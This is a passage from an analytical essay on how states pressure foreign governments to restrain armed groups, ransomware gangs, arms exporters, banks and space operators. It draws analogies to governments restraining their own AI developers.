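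They judge strength by a regime's political cohesion and institutional capacity. A cohesive leadership can recognise that foreign strikes threaten the country and agree on a response. Institutional capacity lets it carry out that response even if the public dislikes it. *Analyzing Triadic Coercion in South Asia*, a review of the book in South Asian Voices, lists the measures as institutional competence, political legitimacy at home and control of territory. The argument would be circular if strength were measured by whether the regime restrained the group, but none of these measures depends on that. Assessing legitimacy and cohesion still requires a good deal of judgement from the historian.

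Egypt is their clearest example. Palestinians crossed into Israel from Egyptian-controlled Gaza in the early 1950s, and Israel retaliated against Egyptian targets. King Farouk's government and the officers who overthrew him in 1952 both wanted to prevent the crossings, but neither had enough police or authority in Gaza. After the Suez War of 1956, President Nasser had far more authority at home, and his government effectively closed the border to attackers for the next decade.

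But Israel's performance in the war also gave Nasser more reason to avoid another one, as Pearlman and Atzili acknowledge. United Nations peacekeepers also patrolled the Egyptian side of the line from soon after the war until 1967, which made infiltration harder whatever Egypt's government did. The case therefore fits the argument but doesn't show how much of the calm on the border came from a stronger regime.

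In Syria, the Baath Party took power in 1963 but split into rival factions. Pearlman (2019) explains that these factions competed by giving Palestinian groups unprecedented support and freedom. Israeli strikes failed because of the same divisions. Hafez al-Assad took control in 1970 and built a stable regime, and Atzili, in *Israel's Next War with Hezbollah*, writes that Israeli threats against it worked as intended. Assad kept his own border quiet but continued to support Palestinian groups based in Lebanon, so Israel gained less than the quiet border suggests.

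Israel first developed the strategy against Jordan in the 1950s. Jordan did not act decisively until September 1970, when King Hussein sent his army against Palestinian groups that had hijacked airliners and were challenging his rule. Keeping his throne was a stronger motive than avoiding Israeli raids. Many of the fighters he expelled went to Lebanon, where the government was much weaker.

During the second Palestinian uprising, which began in 2000, Israel punished the Palestinian Authority to make it suppress Hamas and Islamic Jihad. Israeli forces bombed the Authority's police stations and security headquarters, damaging the organisations that would have had to arrest the militants. A state that sanctions another government to make it control its AI developers could make the same mistake if the sanctions deprive that government's inspectors of testing equipment or foreign experts they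 need.

### Lebanon in 2006 and 2026

Lebanon is the standard example of a host state that cannot control an armed group on its territory. Hezbollah, a Shiite party with its own army and Iranian backing, captured two Israeli soldiers in a cross-border raid in July 2006. Israel's chief of staff, Dan Halutz, wanted to strike Lebanese infrastructure until the government took responsibility for its border. In a cabinet meeting that August, a minister asked him whether the Lebanese government could stop Hezbollah even if it wanted to. According to Pearlman and Atzili, Halutz reportedly replied that this was "not my business".

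In the six years before the war, Hezbollah had killed about four Israelis a year. The war killed 165 Israelis, about as many as would have died in 40 years at the earlier rate. Pearlman and Atzili found no sign that Israeli leaders made this calculation. They explain the choice by strategic culture, meaning habits and beliefs that make retaliation seem right whether or not it works.

The 2006 war in Lebanon provides only limited evidence about whether pressure on a host state can restrain an armed group. The United States wanted to protect Lebanon's prime minister, so Israel officially decided not to target the Lebanese state, although its army still did so to some extent. The border was mostly quiet from the end of the war until October 2023. Soon after the war, Hezbollah's leader said he would not have ordered the raid if he had known it would lead to such a war. This is evidence that Israel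 deterred Hezbollah directly, since the Lebanese government had gained no more control over the group.

By 2025 another war with Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah. That August the Lebanese government ordered that only the state hold weapons, and in January 2026 the army said it had largely completed the first phase, south of the Litani River. In June an American-mediated arrangement provided for pilot zones under the army's sole control. Eurasia Review's *A Little Headroom In Lebanon*, an opinion piece, cites an assessment from mid-November 2026 that none of the first zones had been formally certified. The two sides had no independent way to verify compliance that both accepted.

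The Lebanese government's will to disarm Hezbollah therefore grew faster than its capacity to do so. It also had little assurance that compliance would bring relief. Israel's defence minister said that Israeli forces would stay until Hezbollah had disarmed, Hamas was dismantled and threats from Syria were gone, according to Arab News' *Lebanon caught in crossfire of Hezbollah disarmament and Israeli occupation*. Lebanon's government controls neither Hamas in Gaza nor events in Syria. According to Yeni Safak's *Israeli forces pose 'greatest threat' to Lebanon*, Lebanon's army commander, whose soldiers would have to disarm Hezbollah, called the Israeli military the greatest threat to the country. If a home government were told that sanctions would continue until every country had restrained its AI developers, it would have the same reason to doubt that its own effort mattered.

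### Strength, leverage and help

The South Asian Voices reviewer tested the argument on two further cases. In the 1990s, separatists from north-eastern India set up camps in Bhutan, and Bhutan's government ignored them because they did not threaten it. From 1999 India made clear that it would not accept the camps, and Bhutan began to see the groups as a threat to itself. India trained and aided the Bhutanese army and did not attack on its own. In December 2003 Bhutan expelled the groups in its first military operation in 140 years.

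The reviewer treats Bhutan as a case of coercing a strong regime, but Bhutan was strong enough only after several years of preparation and help from India. The case supports the idea that capacity matters and also shows that the state applying pressure can provide some of that capacity.

The second case is less convincing. India ran covert attacks inside Pakistan in the 1980s to end Pakistani support for Sikh separatists. The reviewer counts an agreement between the two countries' intelligence chiefs as a success against a strong military ruler, General Zia. But the violence in Indian Punjab peaked about three years after Zia died in 1988.

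Sobelman (2023), in *Re-conceptualizing triangular coercion in International Relations*, proposes testing instead whether the group depends on the state under pressure, which would give that state leverage over it. Lebanon in the 1990s had little leverage over Hezbollah, which had its own weapons and income from abroad, and Israel's threats failed. This test is useful for AI because a government can be strong and still have little leverage over a particular company. A country that only hosts a data centre the developer rents may lose that business as soon as it issues an order, whereas the government of the country where the developer has its staff, chips and shareholders can withhold much more.

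### Making a local partner comply

*Proxy Wars* (Berman and Lake, 2019) examines how powerful states get local governments or militias to suppress violence for them. Its nine cases run from Denmark under German occupation to Iraq after the American invasion of 2003. Local partners usually complied when the powerful state rewarded effort and punished a lack of it in ways that suited the partners' domestic politics. If the two sides wanted very different things, the powerful state had to act directly or give up.

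In the Irregular Warfare Podcast's *Proxy Wars, Part 2* (2020), Eli Berman said that the partners always cheated when they had the chance, and that many used the money and training they received against political rivals. In *Book Talk*, Berman (2021) reported that in six of the nine cases the powerful state responded by tightening its incentives and monitoring, and then got compliance. In the remaining cases, it mostly chose not to apply serious incentives, so those cases provide little evidence about whether incentives would have worked.

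The United States trained and equipped an army for Iraqi Prime Minister Nouri al-Maliki, and expected him to use it against al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch and to share power with the Sunni minority. But Maliki depended on a narrow Shia coalition and had little interest in governing Sunni areas fairly. American money increased his capacity but did not change his aims. Ryan Crocker, a former American ambassador to Iraq, objected on a podcast to calling Maliki a proxy. He thought the only real American proxies in Iraq were Sunni tribal fighters whom the United States armed and paid, and he regretted not pressing Maliki harder to hire them.

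Yemen's president, Ali Abdullah Saleh, failed his American partners for another reason. Berman describes him as willing to comply until mixed signals from Washington made him unsure he would be rewarded. This supports a point from the model of the government's choice, that a government will make the effort only if it expects better treatment in return.

These lessons apply only partly to AI. In most of the nine cases, the powerful state could withhold aid, arms or protection from a dependent partner, and it often had its own people in the country who could see what the partner did. A state that fears an American or Chinese AI project has far less to withhold from the American or Chinese government, and it has no inspectors there. Schultz's enforcement problem, in which a government secretly breaks its side of a bargain, is therefore harder to solve between AI rivals than between a patron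 and a client.

### The Taliban and al-Qaeda

Osama bin Laden, the founder of al-Qaeda, lived in Sudan until May 1996, when Sudan made him leave after the United States, Saudi Arabia and others pressed it over the militants it sheltered. He moved to Afghanistan. As with the tankers that Panama struck off its register, the host's compliance moved the problem to a place where foreign governments had less influence.

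The Taliban captured Kabul a few months later and came to hold about nine-tenths of Afghanistan. On 7 August 1998 al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing 224 people. The United States fired cruise missiles at camps in Afghanistan two weeks later and demanded that the Taliban hand bin Laden over. The UN Security Council joined the effort in three steps:

- In December 1998, Resolution 1214 demanded that the Taliban stop sheltering and training terrorists.
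- In October 1999, Resolution 1267 demanded that they surrender bin Laden to a country where he would face justice. When they did not, the Council banned flights by Taliban aircraft and froze Taliban funds abroad.
- In December 2000, Resolution 1333 added an arms embargo on the Taliban and demanded that they close the training camps.

American officials raised the issue of bin Laden with the Taliban more than 30 times between 1996 and the summer of 2001, by the State Department's count, and warned that the United States would hold the Taliban responsible for further attacks. The Taliban kept refusing to give him up. They asked for evidence, offered to try him themselves, and had their supreme court declare him innocent.

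The Taliban probably had the power to act. In July 2000 their leader, Mullah Omar, banned growing opium poppies, the livelihood of many Afghan farmers. UN surveyors found that the area under poppies fell from about 82,000 hectares that year to under 8,000 in 2001. A government that could enforce this ban on its own supporters could probably have closed some well-known camps. Seizing bin Laden would have been harder, since he had several thousand trained men, but the Taliban never seriously tried.

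The Taliban had reasons to keep sheltering Osama bin Laden. According to the 9/11 Commission, al-Qaeda may have paid them $10 million to $20 million a year. Al-Qaeda fighters also helped them fight their remaining Afghan opponents in the civil war. Mullah Omar, the Taliban's leader, considered bin Laden a guest and a fellow Muslim whom he could not honourably surrender to a non-Muslim power.

The penalties were small compared with these benefits. Only three countries recognised the Taliban's government and it had little foreign trade, so a flight ban and frozen accounts did it little harm. Threats of harsher punishment were also hard to believe, because the United States did not retaliate after al-Qaeda killed 17 sailors on the destroyer *Cole* in October 2000.

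Pressure can also fail when the threat is strong. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President Bush publicly demanded that the Taliban hand over bin Laden and close the training camps, and it was clear that the United States would attack if they refused. A council of Afghan clerics recommended asking bin Laden to leave voluntarily, but Omar would not force him out. American bombing began on 7 October, and the Taliban lost Kabul in November and their last major city in December. A government may accept its own destruction if restraining the group would betray the beliefs that its authority rests on.

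The same inquiry found that Omar had opposed a major attack on the United States that year, but bin Laden went ahead anyway. The Taliban had neither ordered nor wanted the attack, but they were punished for it because they had let its planners work undisturbed. A government that gives an AI developer complete freedom takes a similar risk, although it would have much better means of stopping the developer.

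### Attacking the group without the host's consent

When a host state will not or cannot stop an armed group, a threatened state may attack the group and claim self-defence under the "unwilling or unable" doctrine. The threatened state does not have to show that the host controlled the group, as it would to attribute the group's actions to the host. The United States, Canada, Australia and Turkey each used versions of this argument in 2014 and 2015 to justify striking Islamic State in Syria without the Syrian government's consent.

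Syria objected at the time, and Mexico and Brazil have since challenged the doctrine at the United Nations. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, holds that states should not reinterpret the UN Charter's right of self-defence. The critics fear that strong states will decide for themselves which weak ones have failed to keep order. The International Court of Justice has not settled the matter. In 2005 it rejected Uganda's claim that its operations in Congo were self-defence, because Congo was not responsible for the rebels' attacks. It declined to say whether large-scale attacks by irregular forces could ever justify such a claim.

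Under the doctrine, a host state may lose its protection from foreign force whether it is unwilling or unable to stop attacks from its territory. That makes sense if the aim is to stop the next attack, but it means an unable host gains nothing by trying harder.

### Russia and ransomware

Criminal hackers resemble AI developers more than guerrillas do, because they write software, hire engineers and do harm abroad from ordinary offices and flats. Ransomware gangs use software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The larger gangs rent this software to other criminals for a share of the ransom. Messages leaked from one gang, Conti, in 2022 showed that it employed salaried programmers and recruiters. Many of these gangs operate from Russia.

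In May 2021 a gang called DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half the fuel used on the American east coast. The company shut its pipeline for five days and paid the gang about $4.4 million. President Biden said he had no evidence that the Russian government was involved, but that Russia had some responsibility to deal with criminals on its territory. He threatened Russia for hosting the gang, without accusing it of the attack.

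At a summit in Geneva on 16 June, Biden gave President Putin a list of 16 kinds of infrastructure that should be off limits. Less than three weeks later another Russian-speaking gang, REvil, attacked customers of the software company Kaseya and locked the files of up to 1,500 businesses. After telephoning Putin on 9 July, Biden said he expected Russia to act once the United States supplied enough information about the culprits, and that there would be consequences if Russia did not. REvil's websites vanished within days, for reasons nobody has established, but returned in September. That month the FBI's deputy director said he had seen no sign of a Russian crackdown. American agencies and foreign partners then broke into REvil's servers and forced it offline in October.

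On 14 January 2022 Russia's security service, the FSB, announced that it had raided 25 addresses linked to 14 REvil suspects at the request of the United States. Officers seized more than 426 million roubles, other currency and 20 expensive cars. An American official said that one of the men arrested was also behind the Colonial Pipeline attack. Russia was massing troops near Ukraine at the time, and many observers thought the arrests were meant to show Washington what cooperation it might lose if it opposed Russia.

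Russia invaded Ukraine six weeks later. In April a Russian official said that the United States had closed its cybersecurity channel with Russia, and Russian lawyers complained that the Americans had stopped sending evidence. Eight suspects went to court, on charges that mainly concerned stolen payment-card data and malicious software. In October 2024 a court in St Petersburg sentenced four of them to between four and a half and six years. The other four pleaded guilty and received five years each in June 2025, but the court released them because of the time they had already spent in detention. None of the eight stood trial for extorting the American companies whose losses had prompted the demand.

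For the years around the arrests, Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated ransom payments worldwide, and the FBI counted complaints from American victims.

| Year | Payments worldwide (Chainalysis) | Complaints in the United States (FBI) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $905 million | 2,474 |
| 2021 | $983 million | 3,729 |
| 2022 | $567 million | 2,385 |
| 2023 | $1.1 billion | 2,825 |

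In the year of the arrests, payments fell by 42 per cent and complaints by 36 per cent. American pressure may have contributed, but there are other possible explanations. The war began that year and divided gangs that had both Russian and Ukrainian members. A senior American intelligence official thought that sanctions had made it harder for criminals to move money and buy equipment. Victims also became less willing to pay, and the FBI secretly obtained one large gang's decryption keys and gave them to victims. Both figures are incomplete because many victims report nothing. By 2023 payments had reached a new record, so any reduction the arrests caused did not last.

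Russia could have done much more. The FSB found 14 suspects and raided them together once it had orders to. The gangs' behaviour is stronger evidence. Much of their software checks a computer's language settings and shuts down if it finds Russian or certain other languages of the former Soviet Union, and criminal forums forbade attacks on Russian targets. Although their work was secret and illegal, the hackers kept to a limit their government cared about, evidently because they expected the authorities to find and punish them if they didn't.

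Russia lacked the will to stop the hacking gangs. They brought in foreign money and harmed its rivals, and some were useful to the state. British investigators said in 2024 that Russian intelligence had asked one of them, Evil Corp, to carry out attacks and espionage against NATO members, which made Russia a sponsor in that case. Russia made arrests under American pressure only while it still had something to gain from Washington. After the invasion of Ukraine, the United States imposed most of the sanctions it was willing to use, so further penalties over hackers would have added little.

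Western police increasingly relied on attacking the gangs directly. In February 2024 a British-led operation seized the servers of LockBit, then the most active gang, and Chainalysis estimated that ransom payments fell by about a third that year. Victims' refusal to pay also contributed to the fall, and none of it required Moscow's help.

### Reachable companies and powerful governments

AI developers are much easier for their governments to reach than any of these groups. A frontier laboratory is a registered company with named directors, bank accounts, offices and data centres that use as much electricity as a city. Its government can use inspectors and court orders, whereas Jordan had to use its army. The company also cannot easily move to a country with a weaker government, as bin Laden did in 1996, because few such countries could supply the electricity, chips and engineers it needs.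 In their capacity to control domestic groups, the American and Chinese governments look more like Nasser's Egypt after 1956 than like Lebanon, though they still have to understand what their developers are doing.

Those same governments are the hardest to threaten. In an interview with Stacie Goddard in April 2024, Atzili listed four conditions for triadic coercion. The state making the threat must be stronger than the host, at least locally, show its resolve, and make its red lines clear. The host must also be strong enough at home to act. Some of Israel's neighbours were strong at home but still weaker than Israel. No state has that advantage over the United States, and few have it over China. A smaller country that threatened either of them over an AI laboratory would have to expect retaliation in trade, technology or military protection.

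Great powers do sometimes give way, as in one of Sobelman's cases, the end of the 1973 Arab–Israeli war. Israeli troops had surrounded an Egyptian army after a ceasefire, and the Soviet Union warned that it might send its own forces. The United States put its nuclear forces on alert, but it also pressed Israel, which depended on American weapons, to stop and let supplies through. Soviet pressure on the United States thus reached an ally that Washington did not command, but it took a superpower's threat and a risk of nuclear war. Washington also had its own reasons to stop Israel, since it had negotiated the ceasefire and wanted better relations with Egypt. A foreign threat over AI would not need to be nearly as extreme if the home government already wanted to restrain the developer.

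## Pressure on governments over arms exporters, banks and space operators

Arms exporters, banks and satellite operators resemble AI developers more closely than armed groups or ransomware gangs do. They are lawful companies that depend on licences, and most of their governments have working ministries, police and courts. Several governments that had the means to act still took years to respond to harm their companies did abroad.

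### Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies used a committee in Paris, COCOM, to agree on a list of technology that their companies should not sell to communist countries. COCOM was not based on a treaty and could not penalise anyone, so each government had to enforce the list at home. According to *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989), the United States overlooked its allies' evasions until 1987 because it feared that pressing them would destroy the committee.

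*Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* (Wicken 1988), a study published by the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies, reconstructs a sale of milling machines to the Soviet Union. In late 1979 a Soviet trade organisation began looking for computer-controlled machines to mill large ship propellers. Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics group Toshiba, agreed to supply four for about $17 million. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms manufacturer, supplied the electronic controllers for about $2 million. The machines could cut complex shapes precisely because they worked along nine axes at once, but COCOM's export rules allowed only two.

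Both companies lied to their governments. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* reports that Toshiba Machine told Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) it was exporting a permitted model to improve the electricity supply in Leningrad. Kongsberg claimed to be selling a two-axis controller. Customs officers in both countries relied on the companies' papers and could not check the equipment. The machines went to a Leningrad shipyard in 1983 and 1984, and staff from both companies travelled there to help install them.

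Kongsberg's computer division was close to bankruptcy and needed orders. Wicken adds that many European engineers saw the COCOM rules as a way to protect American industry. Staff who thought the rules illegitimate and had little reason to expect to be caught had a strong incentive to sell.

In December 1985 a former employee of a Japanese trading firm that had helped arrange the deal described it in a letter to COCOM. Pentagon officials later said they had discovered the deal from a series of clues, not from the letter. MITI questioned the companies and believed their denials. A year later two senior Pentagon officials flew to Tokyo with details, but Japan opened a full investigation only after the American defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, contacted his Japanese counterpart.

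Norway moved faster once it heard of the sale. American delegates raised it at a COCOM meeting in late January 1987. The Norwegian trade ministry reviewed Kongsberg's licence applications and found nothing wrong, but Kongsberg had written them to hide the sale. Police began investigating in March and soon confirmed the American account. Norway's defence minister, Johan Jørgen Holst, attributed the early scepticism to previous American allegations that had turned out to be unfounded. Officials had also trusted Kongsberg because it was a large state company, but owning it had not given the government better knowledge of what it sold.

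The American press reported the affair that spring. American officials claimed that the machines had helped the Soviet Union build quieter submarines, and some estimated that restoring the navy's ability to find them would cost $25 billion to $30 billion. Members of Congress smashed Toshiba radios with sledgehammers on the Capitol lawn. They proposed banning both companies' products and making Japan and Norway pay compensation. The House of Representatives passed one measure 415 to 1.

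These estimates of the damage were doubtful. Soviet submarines had been getting quieter since the 1960s, and a Norwegian military researcher who had studied the sale argued that the Americans had exaggerated its effect. Wicken attributes much of the anger to America's trade deficit with Japan, and to Pentagon officials who wanted an example to use against plans to relax export controls. The Japanese and Norwegian governments therefore faced a much larger threat than the sale alone would have produced.

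### How Japan and Norway responded

In June 1987 the Norwegian prime minister, Gro Harlem Brundtland, wrote to President Reagan promising stricter export controls. Holst travelled to Washington to lobby Congress, and told an American newspaper that sanctions were "an absolutely impossible way for allies to deal with each other". Norwegian police collected about 10,000 pages of documents and found that Kongsberg had illegally exported more than 100 control systems to the Soviet Union since 1974. The police had a political reason to be thorough because the government wanted to show that Norway could deal with the crime without American punishment.

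The government also closed Kongsberg's trading company and brought a criminal charge against its manager. Norway had only six officials overseeing export licences, and planned to expand its licensing staff by about half. Parliament passed a new export control law less than 11 months after the first American complaint. The law allows the government to require a permit for technology or services that could help another country's military (Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Act of 18 December 1987 relating to Control of the Export*, 2005).

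Japan passed its new law about 21 months after the letter to COCOM, but only about five months after the American press reports. In 1969 a Tokyo court had ruled that the old law let MITI restrict exports only for economic reasons, and not simply because COCOM restricted them. MITI went on refusing such exports, and exporters rarely objected. According to a later account by the Nomos Corporation, a Washington consultancy, the 1987 amendments gave MITI a clear power to restrict exports for international security.

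The amendments raised the maximum prison sentence from three years to five, the maximum ban on exporting from one year to three, and the maximum fine for a company from three times the value of the goods to five times. On the $17 million sale, the maximum fine would have risen from about $51 million to $85 million. The amendments also made attempted violations punishable.

The change to the time limit for prosecution, which rose from three years to five, was more important. When police arrested the Toshiba Machine executives in 1987, it was too late to charge them over the machines. In March 1988, a court convicted the company and two executives only for supplying parts and software afterwards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. The court fined the company 2 million yen, about $16,000.

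MITI increased its licensing and strategic trade staff from 40 to 103 within about a year, while Japan was holding down public spending. It also asked exporters to write internal control programmes, and nearly 2,200 companies did so. A company could improve its chances of getting a licence by showing that MITI had approved its programme. Because an exporter might need many licences, this gave it a reason to take care even if it expected inspectors to miss an occasional violation.

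The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan curbs sale of illegal technology to Soviet bloc* reported that Japanese exports to the Soviet Union had fallen by about 20 per cent by March 1988. Some companies had begun to avoid all business with communist countries after seeing what happened to Toshiba, whose chairman and president had resigned. An official of a Japanese trade association said these companies saw no reason to take the risk while business at home was good. Their caution probably stopped some lawful sales too.

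Japan had a strong reason to comply, since the United States accounted for about 38 per cent of its trade and the Soviet Union for 1.3 per cent. But American officials doubted that the change would last. MITI still controlled licensing and decided when to consult the foreign ministry, although its main task was to promote trade. Some large trading companies also took the new controls more seriously than others.

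### Sanctions after the reforms

Congress imposed sanctions even though both governments had already tightened their laws. For three years from 28 December 1988, American government agencies could not buy from Toshiba, Kongsberg or the two subsidiaries involved in the sale. *Executive Order 12661* (National Archives, 1988) also banned imports from the two subsidiaries, with exceptions. Toshiba itself could still sell televisions and computers to other American customers.

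The sanctions reached the offending companies directly, so the United States did not have to rely on Tokyo or Oslo to pass on the pressure. They also rewarded the two governments to some extent, because they were narrower than earlier bills, which would have banned all of Toshiba's products. But another government might have concluded that reform would not protect its companies. In papers from September 1987, held in a CIA archive, the State Department argued against mandatory sanctions because it thought working with Japan and Norway to improve their controls would achieve more in the long run, and because it wanted the freedom to adjust its response to each case.

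### The poison gas plant at Rabta

In the 1980s, Libya built a chemical weapons plant at Rabta, south of Tripoli. Imhausen-Chemie, a West German chemical company, played a central part in designing and building it. No treaty yet banned producing chemical weapons, so Zanders argued in *Chemical Weapons Proliferation* (1990) that states needed national and international export controls to stop the spread of plants and raw materials.

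American officials told the West German government about the company's role in November 1988, and the press reported it in early January 1989. The columnist William Safire called the plant "Auschwitz-in-the-sand". The government replied that its investigation had not proved the company guilty. An opinion article in The New York Times (1989) criticized West Germany for rarely having done much to discover or stop dangerous exports.

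The government began to act while still denying that it had known of German involvement. On 10 January it announced that it had ordered several companies to end their business with Libya, and the cabinet agreed on plans for heavier fines and prison sentences of up to five years (Los Angeles Times, *W. Germans Tighten Export Controls, Plan Penalties*, 1989). Prosecutors opened proceedings against Imhausen-Chemie at about the same time (Los Angeles Times, 1989).

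The denials became harder to defend when the government gave parliament a chronology of what it had known. The American senator Jesse Helms used this document in a speech that March. According to Helms (1989), in *Warnings of West German Involvement in Libya's Poison Gas Complex*, West German intelligence had reported in April 1980 that German experts were helping Libya develop a plant for chemical weapons. Helms was a hostile critic, but he was quoting the government's own report. That warning alone could not have convicted Imhausen-Chemie, but it gave officials a reason to examine exports to Libya almost nine years before they acted.

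American pressure included the possibility of force. According to *Germans Promise Tough Sanctions on Firms Exporting Chemical Arms*, by the Jewish news agency JTA, Reagan had spoken publicly about an air strike on the plant, and German leaders were anxious to prevent one. JTA followed the case closely because of the danger to Israel. A strike on Libya would also have embarrassed West Germany, because a West German company had helped build the plant.

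Police arrested the company's owner, Jürgen Hippenstiel-Imhausen, on 10 May 1989, and a court later refused to release him, JTA reported. In June 1990 he was sentenced to five years in prison for illegal exports and tax evasion. By then the plant at Rabta had made mustard gas. A reported fire in March 1990 seemed for a time to have destroyed the plant, but American officials later suspected that Libya had staged it.

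West Germany took longer to change its law than to arrest one businessman. A bill to punish Germans who helped make poison gas abroad was due to become law on 1 January 1990. Parliament had still not voted on it in March because the two governing parties had not brought it forward, according to JTA's *Politics Delay West German Law to Bar Export of Lethal Chemicals* (1990). Parliament passed stricter controls later that year.

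More evidence emerged that German companies had helped Iraq's weapons programmes, and Iraq fired missiles at Israel during the Gulf War of early 1991. The cabinet proposed more measures that February. The opposition Social Democrats said they had long been demanding such steps, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported. A new foreign trade law passed on 14 February 1992, just over three years after newspapers had exposed Imhausen-Chemie. The government told the Bundestag (1992), the German parliament, that this law had essentially completed its reforms.

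The reforms gave customs investigators power to intercept letters and telephone calls, and created a separate federal export office. West Germany could have hired inspectors and passed these laws much earlier, but it was reluctant to burden an economy that depended on exports. It began the reforms after the first scandal and completed them only after a second.

### The list of countries with weak banking controls

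Money for terrorists and drug traffickers often passes through ordinary banks. The G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to write common standards against money laundering. It has also covered terrorist financing since 2001. FATF's influence comes mainly from inspecting countries and publishing a list of those with serious weaknesses, since it can't fine a bank or a government.

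Assessors from other governments and international bodies examine a country's laws and how well its authorities apply them. A country that does badly usually has a year to improve. If it still falls short, FATF can put it on the "grey list" and agree an action plan with its government. FATF reviews the list three times a year and removes a country once inspectors have visited and confirmed the changes. It puts the worst cases, such as North Korea and Iran, on a "black list" and calls on other states to take measures against them.

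A grey listing can cost a country money even when no government imposes a penalty. Banks abroad may ask for more documents, delay payments or close accounts because they fear fines from their own regulators. EU law also requires extra checks on transactions with countries on the EU's high-risk list, which closely follows FATF's.

Suppose a country's banks borrow $10 billion abroad, and foreign lenders demand an extra half a percentage point of interest after the country is listed. The banks then pay $50 million more a year. As with the EU's yellow and red cards for fishing, the listing hurts careful companies as well as careless ones, and only the government can end it.

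Economists disagree about how large these costs are. In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated that a grey listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. In a 2016 study of international payment messages, Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki found that listed countries received up to 10 per cent fewer payments from abroad but sent as many as before. A 2017 study by Olga Balakina, Angelo D'Andrea and Donato Masciandaro found no clear effect on international bank flows. Countries on the list often have other problems that discourage investors, which makes the effect of listing hard to isolate.

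### Faster laws and weak enforcement

In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), the political scientist Julia Morse examined whether the list changes government policy. She compared how quickly listed and unlisted countries made terrorist financing a crime in line with FATF's standards. Listed countries did so faster, and the effect was stronger where a country depended more on international finance. This supports her explanation that banks and investors add to the pressure. If governments had responded only to the embarrassment of being listed, their dependence on foreign money should have mattered less.

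Thailand illustrates the delay that remains. FATF publicly identified weaknesses in Thailand's controls in February 2010 and gave the country a stronger warning two years later. The Thai parliament passed a law against terrorist financing in early 2013, three years after the first listing, and FATF removed the country from the list that June. Thailand's later fishing reforms, under military rule, came much faster.

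Morse's results concern legislation, and critics of FATF object that governments can pass a law to get off the list and then neglect it. A 2022 FATF report partly supports them. It found that the share of countries with satisfactory laws and regulations had risen from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent, but that many of these countries were much less effective at investigating crimes and confiscating money.

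*Global Shell Games* (2014), by Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, provides more direct evidence from an experiment. The researchers posed as customers and sent more than 7,000 emails to firms that set up companies for clients. International standards require such firms to identify their clients, because criminals can use anonymous companies to hide money. Nearly half of the firms that replied did not ask for proper identification, and 22 per cent asked for none at all.

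The same experiment gives some reason to think pressure can improve enforcement. Firms in well-known tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States. Many of those havens had spent years under threat of blacklisting, while nobody had seriously threatened the United States. The threats may not have caused the difference, however, because havens also have a business reason to protect their reputation.

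FATF put Pakistan on its grey list in 2018, partly because the country had failed to act against the finances of armed groups. The listing gave the government a reason to go beyond legislation and prosecute men it had tolerated for years. In February 2020 a Pakistani court convicted Hafiz Saeed, the founder of Lashkar-e-Taiba, which had attacked Mumbai in 2008. Sajid Mir, another senior member, received a prison sentence in 2022, although Pakistani officials had earlier claimed he was dead. FATF removed Pakistan from the list that October. But Pakistan had been on the list twice before, so it had apparently relapsed after earlier pressure ended.

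### States that must answer for private spacecraft

Space is the clearest case in which a treaty makes governments responsible for what lawful companies do. Under Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, states bear international responsibility for national activities in space, including private ones. Private operators need "authorization and continuing supervision" from the appropriate state.

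The 1972 Liability Convention also requires a "launching state" to pay for damage. A launching state is one that launches an object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. It is strictly liable for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight, but for damage in space it is liable only if it or people for whom it is responsible were at fault. One launch can have several launching states, so if an American company sends its satellite up on an Indian rocket, a victim could pursue both governments.

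States have rarely used the convention. In January 1978 the Soviet satellite *Cosmos 954*, which carried a nuclear reactor, scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed about C$6 million for the clean-up and accepted C$3 million in 1981. The Soviet government owned that satellite, and no state has recovered compensation under the convention for damage caused by a private one. The rules have influenced governments mainly by giving them a reason to regulate operators in advance.

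American law passes part of the financial risk on to launch companies through insurance. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calculates how much damage a launch could plausibly do to outsiders, leaving out losses with a chance below about one in 10 million. The company must insure itself for that amount, up to $500 million. It must separately insure against damage to government property, up to $100 million.

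If claims exceed the insurance, the law provides for the US government to pay up to another $1.5 billion in 1989 prices, or about $4 billion today. The company is responsible for anything above that. Congress would have to approve the money, and it has to renew the scheme periodically.

British law, by contrast, requires space operators to repay the government for claims that arise from their activities. This obligation, set by the Outer Space Act 1986, originally had no limit, and satellite companies complained that it made Britain an expensive place to do business. Parliament required a cap in 2015, and the government normally sets it at €60 million for an ordinary satellite mission. The operator usually has to carry insurance for the same amount. The Space Industry Act 2018 has similar rules for launches from Britain, with limits based on the risk of each launch.

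The caps keep pass-through well below 100 per cent in a large accident. If a British satellite caused €600 million of damage and the government had to pay for it, the operator would owe €60 million, or 10 per cent. If an American launch company with $200 million of insurance faced a $2 billion claim, its insurer would also pay 10 per cent. Insurance further weakens the operator's incentive to be careful unless the insurer charges careless operators more.

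Governments accepted these limits because they wanted a space industry and few companies could survive unlimited liability. They also rely on licences to make operators manage risk. An operator has to show before launch that its plans are safe enough, and launching without permission is an offence even if nothing goes wrong.

### The Swarm launch

Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up, tested this system in January 2018 by launching four communications satellites on an Indian rocket without US approval. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites' use of radio, had refused Swarm's application in December 2017. Each satellite was about 10 centimetres square and less than 3 centimetres thick, and the FCC feared that American radar could not track such small objects reliably, so other operators might be unable to avoid them.

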